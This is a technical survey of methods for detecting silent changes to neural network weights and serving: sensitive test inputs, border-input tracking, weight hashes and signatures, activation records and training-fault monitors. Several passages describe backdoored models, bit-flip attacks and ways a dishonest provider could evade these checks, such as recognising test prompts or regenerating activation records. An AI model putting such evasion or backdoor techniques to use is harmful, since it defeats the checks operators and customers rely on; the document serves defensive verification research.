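InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file. She found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing files and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely matched the faults, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims. Her data came from real work, so a change in the tasks could also have contributed to the symptoms.

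Another incident that year did involve different weights. On 12 February 2026, a user of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user's log, posted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), listed GPT-5.2 as the responding model. One forum post is weak evidence, but OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page confirms that safety checks rerouted some requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex and that some versions of the product did not yet notify users.

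OpenAI applied these checks to whole accounts and planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests. With account-level checks, a monitor running on an unaffected account would still have reached GPT-5.3-Codex and missed the substitution. With request-level checks, even a monitor on the affected user's account would probably miss it, because a harmless prompt like "x" should not trigger rerouting.

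## Test inputs chosen to react to small changes

A small weight change moves a network's output much further on some inputs than on others, because the derivative of the output with respect to the weights differs from input to input. In the toy network from the first section, output A leads output B by z_A − z_B = 0.5h₁ − h₂. When h₂ is active, the derivative of this lead with respect to the weight from x₁ to h₂ is −x₁. The derivative is therefore −2 on the input (2, 1), but it is 0 on (1, 2), where the ReLU sets h₂ to zero.

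If the observer sees only the network's answer, an input with a large derivative may still not reveal a weight change. Raising that weight from 1 to 1.01 cuts A's lead on (2, 1) from 0.25 to 0.23, so the network still answers A. On (2, 0.81), A's lead is only 0.0125, and the same change switches the answer to B. This second input is close to a decision boundary, the set of inputs on which two answers tie. Researchers have looked for inputs with large derivatives, inputs near a boundary, and inputs with both properties.

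### Maximising the derivative

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud provider and wants to know whether the provider is still running it. Asking the provider for a checksum doesn't help, because a dishonest provider can compute it from the original file while serving a different model. But the customer can use their own copy of the original model to design inputs whose outputs react to small changes in the weights, called sensitive samples.

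Let f(x; W) be the list of output probabilities for the image x, and let W be a chosen set of q weights. The sensitivity of the image is the sum of all the squared derivatives,

$$S(x) = \sum_i\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial f_i(x;W)}{\partial w_j}\right)^2.$$

He and colleagues start from an ordinary image v₀ and look for the image x that maximises S(x), with ‖x − v₀‖ ≤ ε and every pixel between 0 and 255. Their program computes how S would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises S, and repeats until the image has changed as much as ε allows. The limit ε keeps the image looking natural, so the provider can't easily recognise it as a test.

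A weight change of length ρ in a random direction moves the outputs by an average squared distance of ρ²S/q. A higher S therefore makes the outputs move more on average, but a particular weight change can still be at right angles to all the derivatives and have almost no effect on the outputs.

Maximising S also tends to push an image towards a decision boundary. With two classes, the derivative of a probability p equals p(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit difference, and p(1 − p) is largest at the boundary, where p is one half.

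One image cannot reveal changes to every weight, because small changes to a unit's outgoing weights don't affect the output when the unit's activation is zero. He et al. therefore generated 100 sensitive samples and picked from them one at a time, always taking the image that activated the most units not activated by earlier picks. In one example, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 units.

The table shows how often at least one image got a different top label from the altered model.

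| Change to the model | One image | Two images | Five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as one particular sign | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Weights cut from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

Two ordinary images detected the second change only 10.6% of the time. When the service returned its top three labels instead of just the top one, a single sensitive sample detected all four changes every time.

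These percentages may not hold for other attacks. For the face recogniser, He and colleagues averaged over 10,000 repeated selections of images, apparently against a single altered model. If so, 94.1% is the share of selections that detected one particular backdoor, and the share of different backdoors that the method would detect could be lower. They also computed S only for the weights of the last layer because, they argued, all existing attacks change it. An attacker who knew this could change only the other layers.

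### Searching near a decision boundary

In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) assumed that the service returns only a label. They called their test inputs markers, and a marker is triggered if its label changes. They compared four kinds of marker on three small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

The simplest markers were test images chosen at random. The second kind were images of random black and white pixels. These look nothing like digits, so training does little to constrain the decision boundaries near them. For the third kind, Le Merrer and Trédan added a little random noise to every weight in a copy of the network and kept the test images that the copy labeled differently from the original.

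For the fourth kind, they moved test images just across a boundary. They computed the gradient of the network's error L with respect to each pixel and shifted every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Attackers use the same formula to fool classifiers, typically with a large ε. An ε of 0.25 makes a network misclassify 97.5% of the digits. Le Merrer and Trédan started from a small ε and raised it only until enough images had crossed the boundary, which kept the markers close to it.

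They then altered the networks in four ways: rounding the weights to 8 bits, setting small weights to zero, retraining on 300 images, and embedding a watermark. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of the random test images changed label, so testing with 100 of them missed some of the changes. The boundary markers did best overall. In one network, setting small weights to zero triggered 79% of them, and the watermark triggered 86%. The markers chosen by adding noise did well in another network, where retraining triggered half of them.

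If each marker is triggered independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of s markers reveals the change is

$$c = 1-(1-p)^s.$$

Detecting a change with 99% confidence requires seven markers if p is one half and 459 if p is 1%. In a separate test of a backdoored network, about 45% of the random-pixel images changed label, compared with 5% of ordinary test images. By the formula, ten random-pixel images would detect the backdoor more than 99% of the time, and ten test images about 42% of the time. However, the formula assumes that markers change independently, which is doubtful because markers near the same stretch of boundary tend to change together.

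Very small changes still went undetected. When Le Merrer and Trédan zeroed only the weights below 0.004 in one network, its accuracy changed by 0.02 percentage points, but none of their 100 markers changed label.

Later methods use both ideas. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* moves an ordinary image close to the boundaries between a chosen group of classes by raising the entropy of the probabilities within that group. *SDBF* places its test inputs near steep parts of the boundary, where the derivatives are large.

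Both He et al. and Le Merrer and Trédan rule out false alarms by assuming that an unchanged network always gives the same answer. This assumption fails for a language model on a busy server, especially on inputs closest to a decision boundary, where rounding noise alone can switch the answer. Most of these methods also need the original weights, which customers of a commercial language model don't have.

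### A signal-to-noise ratio for weight changes

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues avoided both problems with Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that detects changes from text alone. B3IT finds its test prompts by querying the service, and it records how often each answer occurs instead of requiring one fixed answer. The researchers derived the method from a theory of which prompts make a small weight change easiest to detect.

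Suppose a customer repeatedly sends one prompt and reads one output token each time. The weights change from θ₀ to θ₀ + εh, where h is a direction of length 1 in the space of weights and ε is the size of the change. How easily the customer can detect the change depends on

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = h^{\top}J^{\top}F^{-1}Jh.$$

J is the matrix of derivatives of the token probabilities with respect to the weights. It has a row for every token except one, whose probability follows from the others because they all sum to 1. The signal is Jh, the rate at which the probabilities change as the weights move along h.

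F describes the noise from sampling. If p is the list of the same token probabilities, then

$$F = \operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top},$$

which is the covariance matrix of a single sampled token, written as a list of zeros with a 1 in the sampled token's place. Many texts use the letter F for the Fisher information, a measure of how much one sample reveals about the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues use it for the inverse of that matrix, so the Fisher information in their formula is F⁻¹.

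With only two possible tokens, J has one row and F is the single number p(1 − p). If p′ is the rate at which p changes along h, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{(p')^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for small changes and many answers, this ratio determines the power of the best possible test. With n answers and a known starting distribution, the power approaches the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds Q − ε√n SNR(h), where Q is the threshold for the chosen false-positive rate. For 90% power at the 1% level, the customer needs

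$$n \approx \frac{13}{\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)}.$$

If SNR²(h) is zero, then Jh is zero, and to first order the change doesn't affect the token probabilities for this prompt. The power of the test then equals its false-positive rate, so the test does no better than raising alarms at random. A direction can give zero for one prompt and not for another, such as a change to the stored vector of a token that appears only in the second prompt. Directions that preserve the model's function give zero for every prompt.

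### What happens at low temperature

Because temperature divides the logits, it affects both the signal and the noise. Chauvin and colleagues show that the ratio at temperature τ is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\operatorname{Var}_p(z'),$$

where z′ lists the rates at which the tokens' logits change along h, and the variance weights each token by its probability. If all the logits rise at the same rate, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

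As τ approaches zero, if one token has the highest logit, its probability approaches 1 and the variance shrinks exponentially. This is much faster than 1/τ² grows, so the ratio also falls to zero. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, they share the probability equally in the limit. The variance then approaches a positive value and the ratio grows without bound, unless the logits of all the tied tokens change at the same rate along the chosen direction. A randomly drawn direction has zero probability of meeting this condition.

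The table gives SNR² for two tokens when the difference between their logits changes at a rate of 1.

| Temperature | Logits tied | One logit lower by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

Now suppose that both tokens have a logit of 5.00 and a weight change raises one of them to 5.01. At temperature τ, the raised token's probability becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01/\tau}}.$$

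At temperature 1, the change raises one token's probability only from 0.5 to about 0.5025, and the customer would need about 520,000 answers to detect the difference. At temperature 0.001, it raises the probability to about 0.99995, so ten answers would almost certainly include both tokens before the change and only one token after it.

A border input is a prompt whose top tokens have tied logits. Chauvin and colleagues found many of them, although in theory ties should almost never happen because logits can take any value. They attribute the ties to limited numerical precision and to variation between runs on a busy server. In the 16-bit format BF16, for example, numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so two logits that differ by less than that can round to the same value. Rounding also limits how small a change the method can detect, since a rise of 0.01 in a logit may disappear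 if the server stores its logits in BF16.

### Finding and testing border inputs

Finding border inputs requires no knowledge of the model. The customer sends many short prompts, usually of a single token, three times each at the lowest temperature the service allows. Any prompt that gets more than one answer is a border input. If a border input has two equally likely answers, three attempts will reveal it three times in four. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that a fourth attempt would be worthwhile only if more than 75% of the prompts were border inputs.

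The customer then samples each border input many times to record its normal answers. At each later check, the customer takes a new sample, and the simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two samples. When two tokens are tied and each sample has n answers, the false-positive rate is at most 4 × 2⁻ⁿ. If the change leaves only one of the two tokens, the chance of missing it is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Chauvin and colleagues prove that no test can bring the sum of these two error rates below 0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ, so the simple test is within a factor of ten of the best possible.

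However, this method works badly with very few new answers, because even if the model is unchanged, an evenly balanced border input gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used five border inputs and measured the total variation distance for each, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. If the old answers were split evenly and the three new ones are identical, the distance is 0.5. The average distance reaches 0.5 if this happens for all five inputs. With an unchanged model, that would occur by chance in about one check in a thousand.

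Using several prompts also helps because each is sensitive to different weight changes. Sampling ten answers to each of five prompts detected changes better than sampling 50 answers to one.

### Results on altered models

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on an extended version of their TinyChange benchmark, with nine language models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They tried 20,000 prompts on each model and found 105 to 1,182 border inputs, or 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. One model began every reply with the same token, so they used its second token instead.

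With 50 old answers and three new ones for each of five prompts, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For the same money, Model Equality Testing, the next-best method that uses only text, reached 0.61 even after Chauvin and colleagues adapted it to temperature 0. Reaching 0.88 with it would cost $67 a year, about thirty times as much. B3IT came close to the accuracy of log probability tracking without using logprobs. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

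### Results on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five on 91 (69%). On a few of these, the model always reasons before it answers, which makes every query more expensive. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see its first token. They left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the 78% may not apply to more expensive models.

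Border inputs depend on the serving system as well as the model. A prompt that was a border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model, compared with 1.07 times for a different model. In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service but none on Amazon's after almost 15,000 requests. Numerical noise may explain the difference. A server without it would give the same answer every time at temperature 0, so the search would find no border inputs.

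B3IT would lose most of its advantage on models whose temperature customers can't set, such as GPT-6 Astra, because a tied prompt at temperature 1 is hardly more sensitive than many other prompts.

Of the 93 endpoints in the earlier search, 53 had at least one border input. Chauvin and colleagues monitored these 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints changed by this measure. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

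One of the eight changes has been publicly confirmed, while none of the 37 found by log probability tracking have been. Together AI announced in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one on 29 January. Two other changes were detected on other providers' endpoints for a DeepSeek model at about the time Together AI replaced that model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that those providers may have made the same switch.

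Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the study of logprobs. That study's very strict threshold could partly explain its lower rate. But eight is a small number, the endpoints were different, and some of the eight may not be weight changes, because a new processor or software library can also break a tie between two tokens.

### Changes that chosen inputs miss

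No choice of inputs can reveal a change that preserves the network's function exactly. Rescaling a ReLU unit by a factor of two normally leaves even the rounding errors the same, because computers store numbers in binary. But swapping two units changes the order in which the next layer adds their contributions, so the sums may round differently. This could change the output for a border input and trigger an alarm, even though the model behaves as well as before.

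Changes that affect only rare inputs, such as a fault in the stored vector of a rare token, may also go undetected. The theorem on low temperatures does little to rule this out. It holds for almost every direction of weight change, so it covers a change in a random direction, but a fault in a single weight or a deliberate edit does not move the weights in a random direction.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant hidden behaviour in a model so that a tester who can only query it cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. This description of the result follows the summary in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024).

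A dishonest provider may have a simpler way to evade these tests if it can recognise them, as with log probability tracking. The test images used by He and colleagues look natural, and Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the customer keeps the markers secret. B3IT's traffic is unusual because it sends single-token prompts repeatedly at the lowest temperature. The initial search costs only about half a cent per endpoint, so a customer can keep finding fresh border inputs, though a new set reveals only changes made after the customer has recorded the model's normal answers to it. Even with fresh inputs, the provider could send every one-token prompt to the original model and all other prompts to a cheaper one.

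## Checking the weights and the computation directly

Anyone who can read the stored weights can compare them with an approved copy instead of inferring a change from activations or outputs. Stored bits don't vary between readings, so any difference can be treated as a change without raising false alarms. The comparison also detects changes that tests on inputs may never reveal, such as a rescaled unit, a fault in the vector of a rare token, or a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

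### Short summaries of the weights

An operator usually compares short summaries instead of two full sets of weights. The simplest summary is a checksum, a small number computed from the data to reveal accidental errors. Suppose the checksum is the sum of four weights, each stored as an 8-bit whole number. In the usual format the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it lowers or raises the weight, and therefore the checksum, by 128.

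| Version | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, −5, 7, 20 | 34 |
| One top bit flipped | −116, −5, 7, 20 | −94 |
| Two top bits flipped | −116, 123, 7, 20 | 34 |

The sum reveals the first fault but not the second, which changes two weights by equal and opposite amounts.

A cryptographic hash of the weights would detect both a flipped bit and a substituted model. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 method, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that produce the same string. Changing a single bit of the weights gives an unrelated hash, so an operator can't use the hash to judge how large a change is.

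An error-correcting code adds enough information to repair some errors as well as detect them. A simple one stores every bit three times and takes the majority value, which corrects an error in any one of the three copies. Practical codes need fewer extra bits, called parity bits, but each code can correct only a limited number of errors.

### Signatures checked during inference

Two groups proposed summaries of the weights in 2021 that take little enough computation to check while the network is running. Both defend against an attack that uses the network's gradients to find the most damaging bits to flip. Random flips barely harmed the 8-bit network in Sateesan and Dushku's tests, but ten flips chosen by this attack cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 image classifier from about 70% to 0.18%.

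Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, divide each layer's weights into groups, compute the sum M of each group, and store two bits of it in protected memory on the chip:

$$S_A = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{256} \right\rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \left\lfloor \frac{M}{128} \right\rfloor \bmod 2.$$

Flipping one top bit changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions would cancel, as in the table, so a secret key determines which weights to negate before they are added. If the key negates only the second weight, the original sum becomes 44 and the two flips change it to −212, which changes S_A. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell which pairs of flips will cancel. Each group also combines weights from distant parts of the layer, so flips in neighbouring weights rarely fall in the same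 group.

In 100 attacks on ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 96% of the bit flips on average. One detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, so the share of attacks that go undetected is much smaller than the share of flips that do. Li and colleagues simulated attacks that flipped ten most significant bits in a layer of 512 weights, divided into groups of 32, and about one attack in 100,000 went undetected.

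The stored bits for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 kilobytes, and checking them added 1.83% to the inference time. CRC, a standard checksum, needed 36.4 kilobytes and added about 10%. After an alarm, RADAR sets every weight in the affected group to zero, which restored accuracy to between 61% and 66%, depending on the group size. The paper's abstract reports better figures, with under 1% extra time and accuracy above 69%. The time figure leaves out the time needed to spread the groups across the layer, and the detailed results don't support the accuracy figure.

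Most small changes to the weights leave RADAR's two bits the same, so RADAR is unsuited to detecting fine-tuning. In the example, raising the first weight from 12 to 13 makes the sum 35 and changes neither bit. An attacker could also flip the second-highest bits of weights rather than the top bits, although in a smaller network this took about 30 flips to do as much damage as ten flips of the top bit. Storing a third bit protects against that attack.

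Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a hash in which every weight affects the result. Their method takes a layer's 8-bit weights x₁, x₂ and so on in a secret order and computes

$$h_i = T[h_{i-1} \oplus x_i],$$

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. T is a table that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in scrambled order. The final h is the layer's signature.

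If one weight changes, the two versions of h differ from that point on, because T never maps two different numbers to the same result. HASHTAG therefore always detects a single changed weight in a layer it checks. If several weights change, a later change can return h to its original value, with probability 1/256. An attacker who knew the table and the order could choose the last change to do this, which is one reason the hash is not cryptographic.

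To save time, HASHTAG checks only the layers the attack is most likely to target. It estimates how much reversing each weight's sign would change the network's error, then ranks the layers by their most sensitive weights. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers. Checking one to five layers was enough to detect every attack with no false alarms. The checks needed at most 1.3 kilobytes of storage and took less than 1% of the inference time on an embedded graphics processor.

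HASHTAG checks only as many layers as it needed to detect all the tested attacks, so its perfect score may not carry over to other attacks. In MobileNetV2, which has the most layers of the six networks, it checked 5 of 53 layers and would miss any change confined to the other 48.

### Parity hidden inside the weights

RADAR and HASHTAG need protected memory for their signatures, but *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) stores parity bits in the weights themselves. It injects errors into each layer to find the layers where they do the most damage. It then computes parity for the top few bits of the weights in those layers and stores it in the lowest bits of the weights in less sensitive layers, where small changes have little effect. A secret key determines how to read the parity and which weights share a block.

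For language models, each block contains the top four bits of 12 weights, and the code can correct up to 12 wrong bits. An attack that flips only sign bits can cause at most one error per weight, or 12 per block, so SANAI can repair any such attack on the protected layers. In one test, 160 chosen bit flips cut Llama 3 8B's score on the MMLU exam questions from 70% to 37%, and SANAI restored it to 70%.

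Under random errors, some models lost more accuracy than the headline claim of about one percentage point with up to 12% of bits wrong. With 12% wrong, ResNet-18 fell from 95.1% to 93.1% on small photographs, and a larger image classifier, ViT-B/16, fell from 85.6% to 77.9%. Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9% with only 6% of bits wrong. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues attribute Qwen's drop to storing some of the parity in the layers under attack. Most of their tests assume that the layers holding the parity have no errors. When those layers had errors too, ResNet-18's accuracy at the 12% rate was 89.3%.

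They also designed a circuit that checks parity as the chip loads the weights. It detects every single-bit flip and adds 0.41% to the chip's area, but it only raises an alarm, so software has to do the repair.

Parity that tolerates small changes is poor evidence that the weights are unchanged. In two image classifiers, it remained perfectly readable after ten passes of fine-tuning at moderate learning rates. An operator who wants to rule out any change still needs a cryptographic hash, computed after embedding the parity because embedding alters the weights.

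### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash covers only the bytes it was computed from. A server typically copies the weights from a file into its processors' memory, and may convert them to another format or divide them among several processors on the way. A hash of the file can't reveal a bit that flips in that memory or stop a dishonest provider from serving a different model.

Remote attestation narrows this second gap. A processor with a built-in secret key hashes the software and data it loads and signs the hashes, so a remote verifier can check what it loaded. The verifier has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the software that computes the hashes. A signature made at loading time also can't be used to detect memory faults that occur later.

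Attestation also doesn't help if the list of hashed items omits something that affects the answers. For the language models with a learned correction, described at the start, a hash of the shipped file would have matched throughout, so the operator would have to hash the correction too.

A model with correct weights can also give wrong answers if the arithmetic is wrong. Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 affected many users without altering any weights, and a faulty chip can miscalculate even when the weights match their hash.

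Finally, a hash can't show that the approved weights were free of defects. If someone installs a backdoor before the operator records the reference hash, every later check of those weights will pass.

A legitimate update also produces a mismatch, so the operator has to record a new reference for each release. For Cursor's Composer, at one release every five hours, that would be about five a day. The operator also needs a new reference when engineers rotate a model or convert it to another number format, even if its outputs barely change. Anyone who can replace both the weights and the reference can defeat the check, so the operator has to protect the reference and control who may approve a new one. A matching hash then confirms that the release is the approved one, but the operator still needs tests to find out whether its behaviour has got worse.

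### Recomputing an answer from a compact record

A verifier with a trusted copy of the weights can check the computation behind a particular answer. The provider records the activations it computed, and the verifier runs the same text through the trusted copy and compares the resulting activations with the record. The monitors in earlier sections average activations over many inputs, whereas this check compares them for the same input. In the two-unit network whose answers were swapped, comparing activations for the input (1, 0) would reveal the change, which no average would show.

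A cryptographic hash of the activations would be the most compact record, but it fails on ordinary graphics processors. Rounding differences change a few activations slightly on every run, and even one different bit produces an unrelated hash. A cryptographic proof that the provider did the computation correctly avoids the recomputation, but it is slow to generate. *TOPLOC* cites zkLLM, a method that takes 986 seconds to generate a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights. At one proof per token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

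TOPLOC's own method selects the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer once every 32 tokens. Large activations vary less between runs because rounding errors mostly affect small ones. Storing positions and values directly would take six bytes per activation, so to save space the method stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all the points. For example, if the two largest activations were 10 at position 3 and 14 at position 5, the line P(x) = 2x + 4 would pass through both, and the method would store only 2 and 4. The verifier finds the largest activations in its own run and checks whether P gives nearly the same values at their positions. The actual method uses modular arithmetic on whole numbers to avoid rounding problems in the polynomial.

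The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the final activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

For each of the 128 values, the verifier checks whether the exponents match and, if they do, compares the fractions. It rejects the record if more than 38 exponents differ or if the fractions differ too much on average. The table gives the number of mismatched exponents in tests on several language models.

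| What differed between provider and verifier | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the hardware or the software for attention | at most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| The model | at least 125 |

The method classified every case correctly, but the thresholds came from the same kinds of measurement, so these results don't show that its false-positive rate would be zero elsewhere. Hidden instructions are a useful test because they change the answers without changing the weights, so a hash of the weights could not detect them.

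Small weight changes are harder to detect. *TOPLOC* acknowledges that detecting slight fine-tuning would require a more sensitive method. It also acknowledges that 8-bit arithmetic may be reliably distinguishable from 16-bit arithmetic only when the provider and verifier use the same hardware and software. Someone might also search for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors, which could make an honest provider fail the check.

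A provider can cheat more directly by having a small model write the answer and then running the finished text once through the large model to produce the record. The activations would be genuine even though the large model chose none of the words. Detecting this requires checking how the provider selected the tokens. The token comparison in *DiFR*, by Karvonen and colleagues, checks whether a trusted copy of the large model would have chosen the same tokens.

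*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also uses verification, but to look for stolen weights leaving a server. The earlier methods it cites include LOGIC, which verifies log probabilities. All of these checks need someone with access to the right weights, so a customer of a closed model can't carry them out alone.

### Silent data corruption during training

During training, unlike in deployment, the weights are supposed to change at every step, so no reference hash exists for the next set. An arithmetic error can become a permanent part of the model. An operator who then hashes the finished weights records the damaged version as the approved one.

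In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied lasting defects in graphics processors. They simulated faults in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. They then did 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 language models on 16 processors, making one processor faulty by replaying patterns that the chip's own checks would miss.

Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, finished with a perplexity within 1% of normal. In the runs that Tyagi and colleagues call "gradual drift", the training loss looked the same as in a fault-free run while the weights moved steadily away from the fault-free ones. Different weights do not always make a model behave worse, but these models also scored lower on tests of reading and reasoning, which monitoring only the loss would not have revealed.

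Faults could also make some results much worse while barely changing the median. When a fault occurred at every training step in the 16-bit format FP16, the median final perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but the 95th percentile was 192.4.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, studied brief arithmetic errors and found that the most visible faults were not always the most harmful. Errors in the queries and keys of a transformer's attention caused only a small immediate change in the loss but the largest change at the end of training. Later operations shrink these errors, so a monitor placed after those operations detects little of them.

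Their system therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares a 128-bit fingerprint of each result. Both runs use the same inputs, weights and processor, so the system can require an exact match. A brief fault is unlikely to corrupt both runs in the same way.

To detect faults elsewhere in the forward computation, the system measures how much the overall size of the residual stream grows in four layers, both after attention and after the block that follows it. Six processors train copies of the same model on different data, and the system raises an alarm when the growth on one processor differs too much from the growth on the others.

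The table gives the performance of this activation monitor alone, at the threshold that Xia and colleagues chose.

| Model | Faults caught, 10 wrong values | Faults caught, 100,000 wrong values | False alarms in 200 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17 of 48 (35%) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7 of 48 (15%) | 32 of 48 (67%) | 0 |

At the most sensitive threshold, the monitor caught all 96 faults in Llama but also raised alarms on 16.5% of clean steps. For Qwen, it caught no more faults at that threshold than at the chosen one, and it raised alarms on 8.5% of clean steps.

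The complete system also rescales the gradients so that bit flips in them do less harm, and it repeats any training step that raises an alarm. It added 1.65% to the training time for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen. With 100,000 wrong values per fault, unprotected training broke down, while both protected models finished with a loss about 0.0006 above normal. With ten wrong values per fault, Llama's final loss without protection was 0.017 above normal, and monitoring the loss for sudden jumps made no difference.
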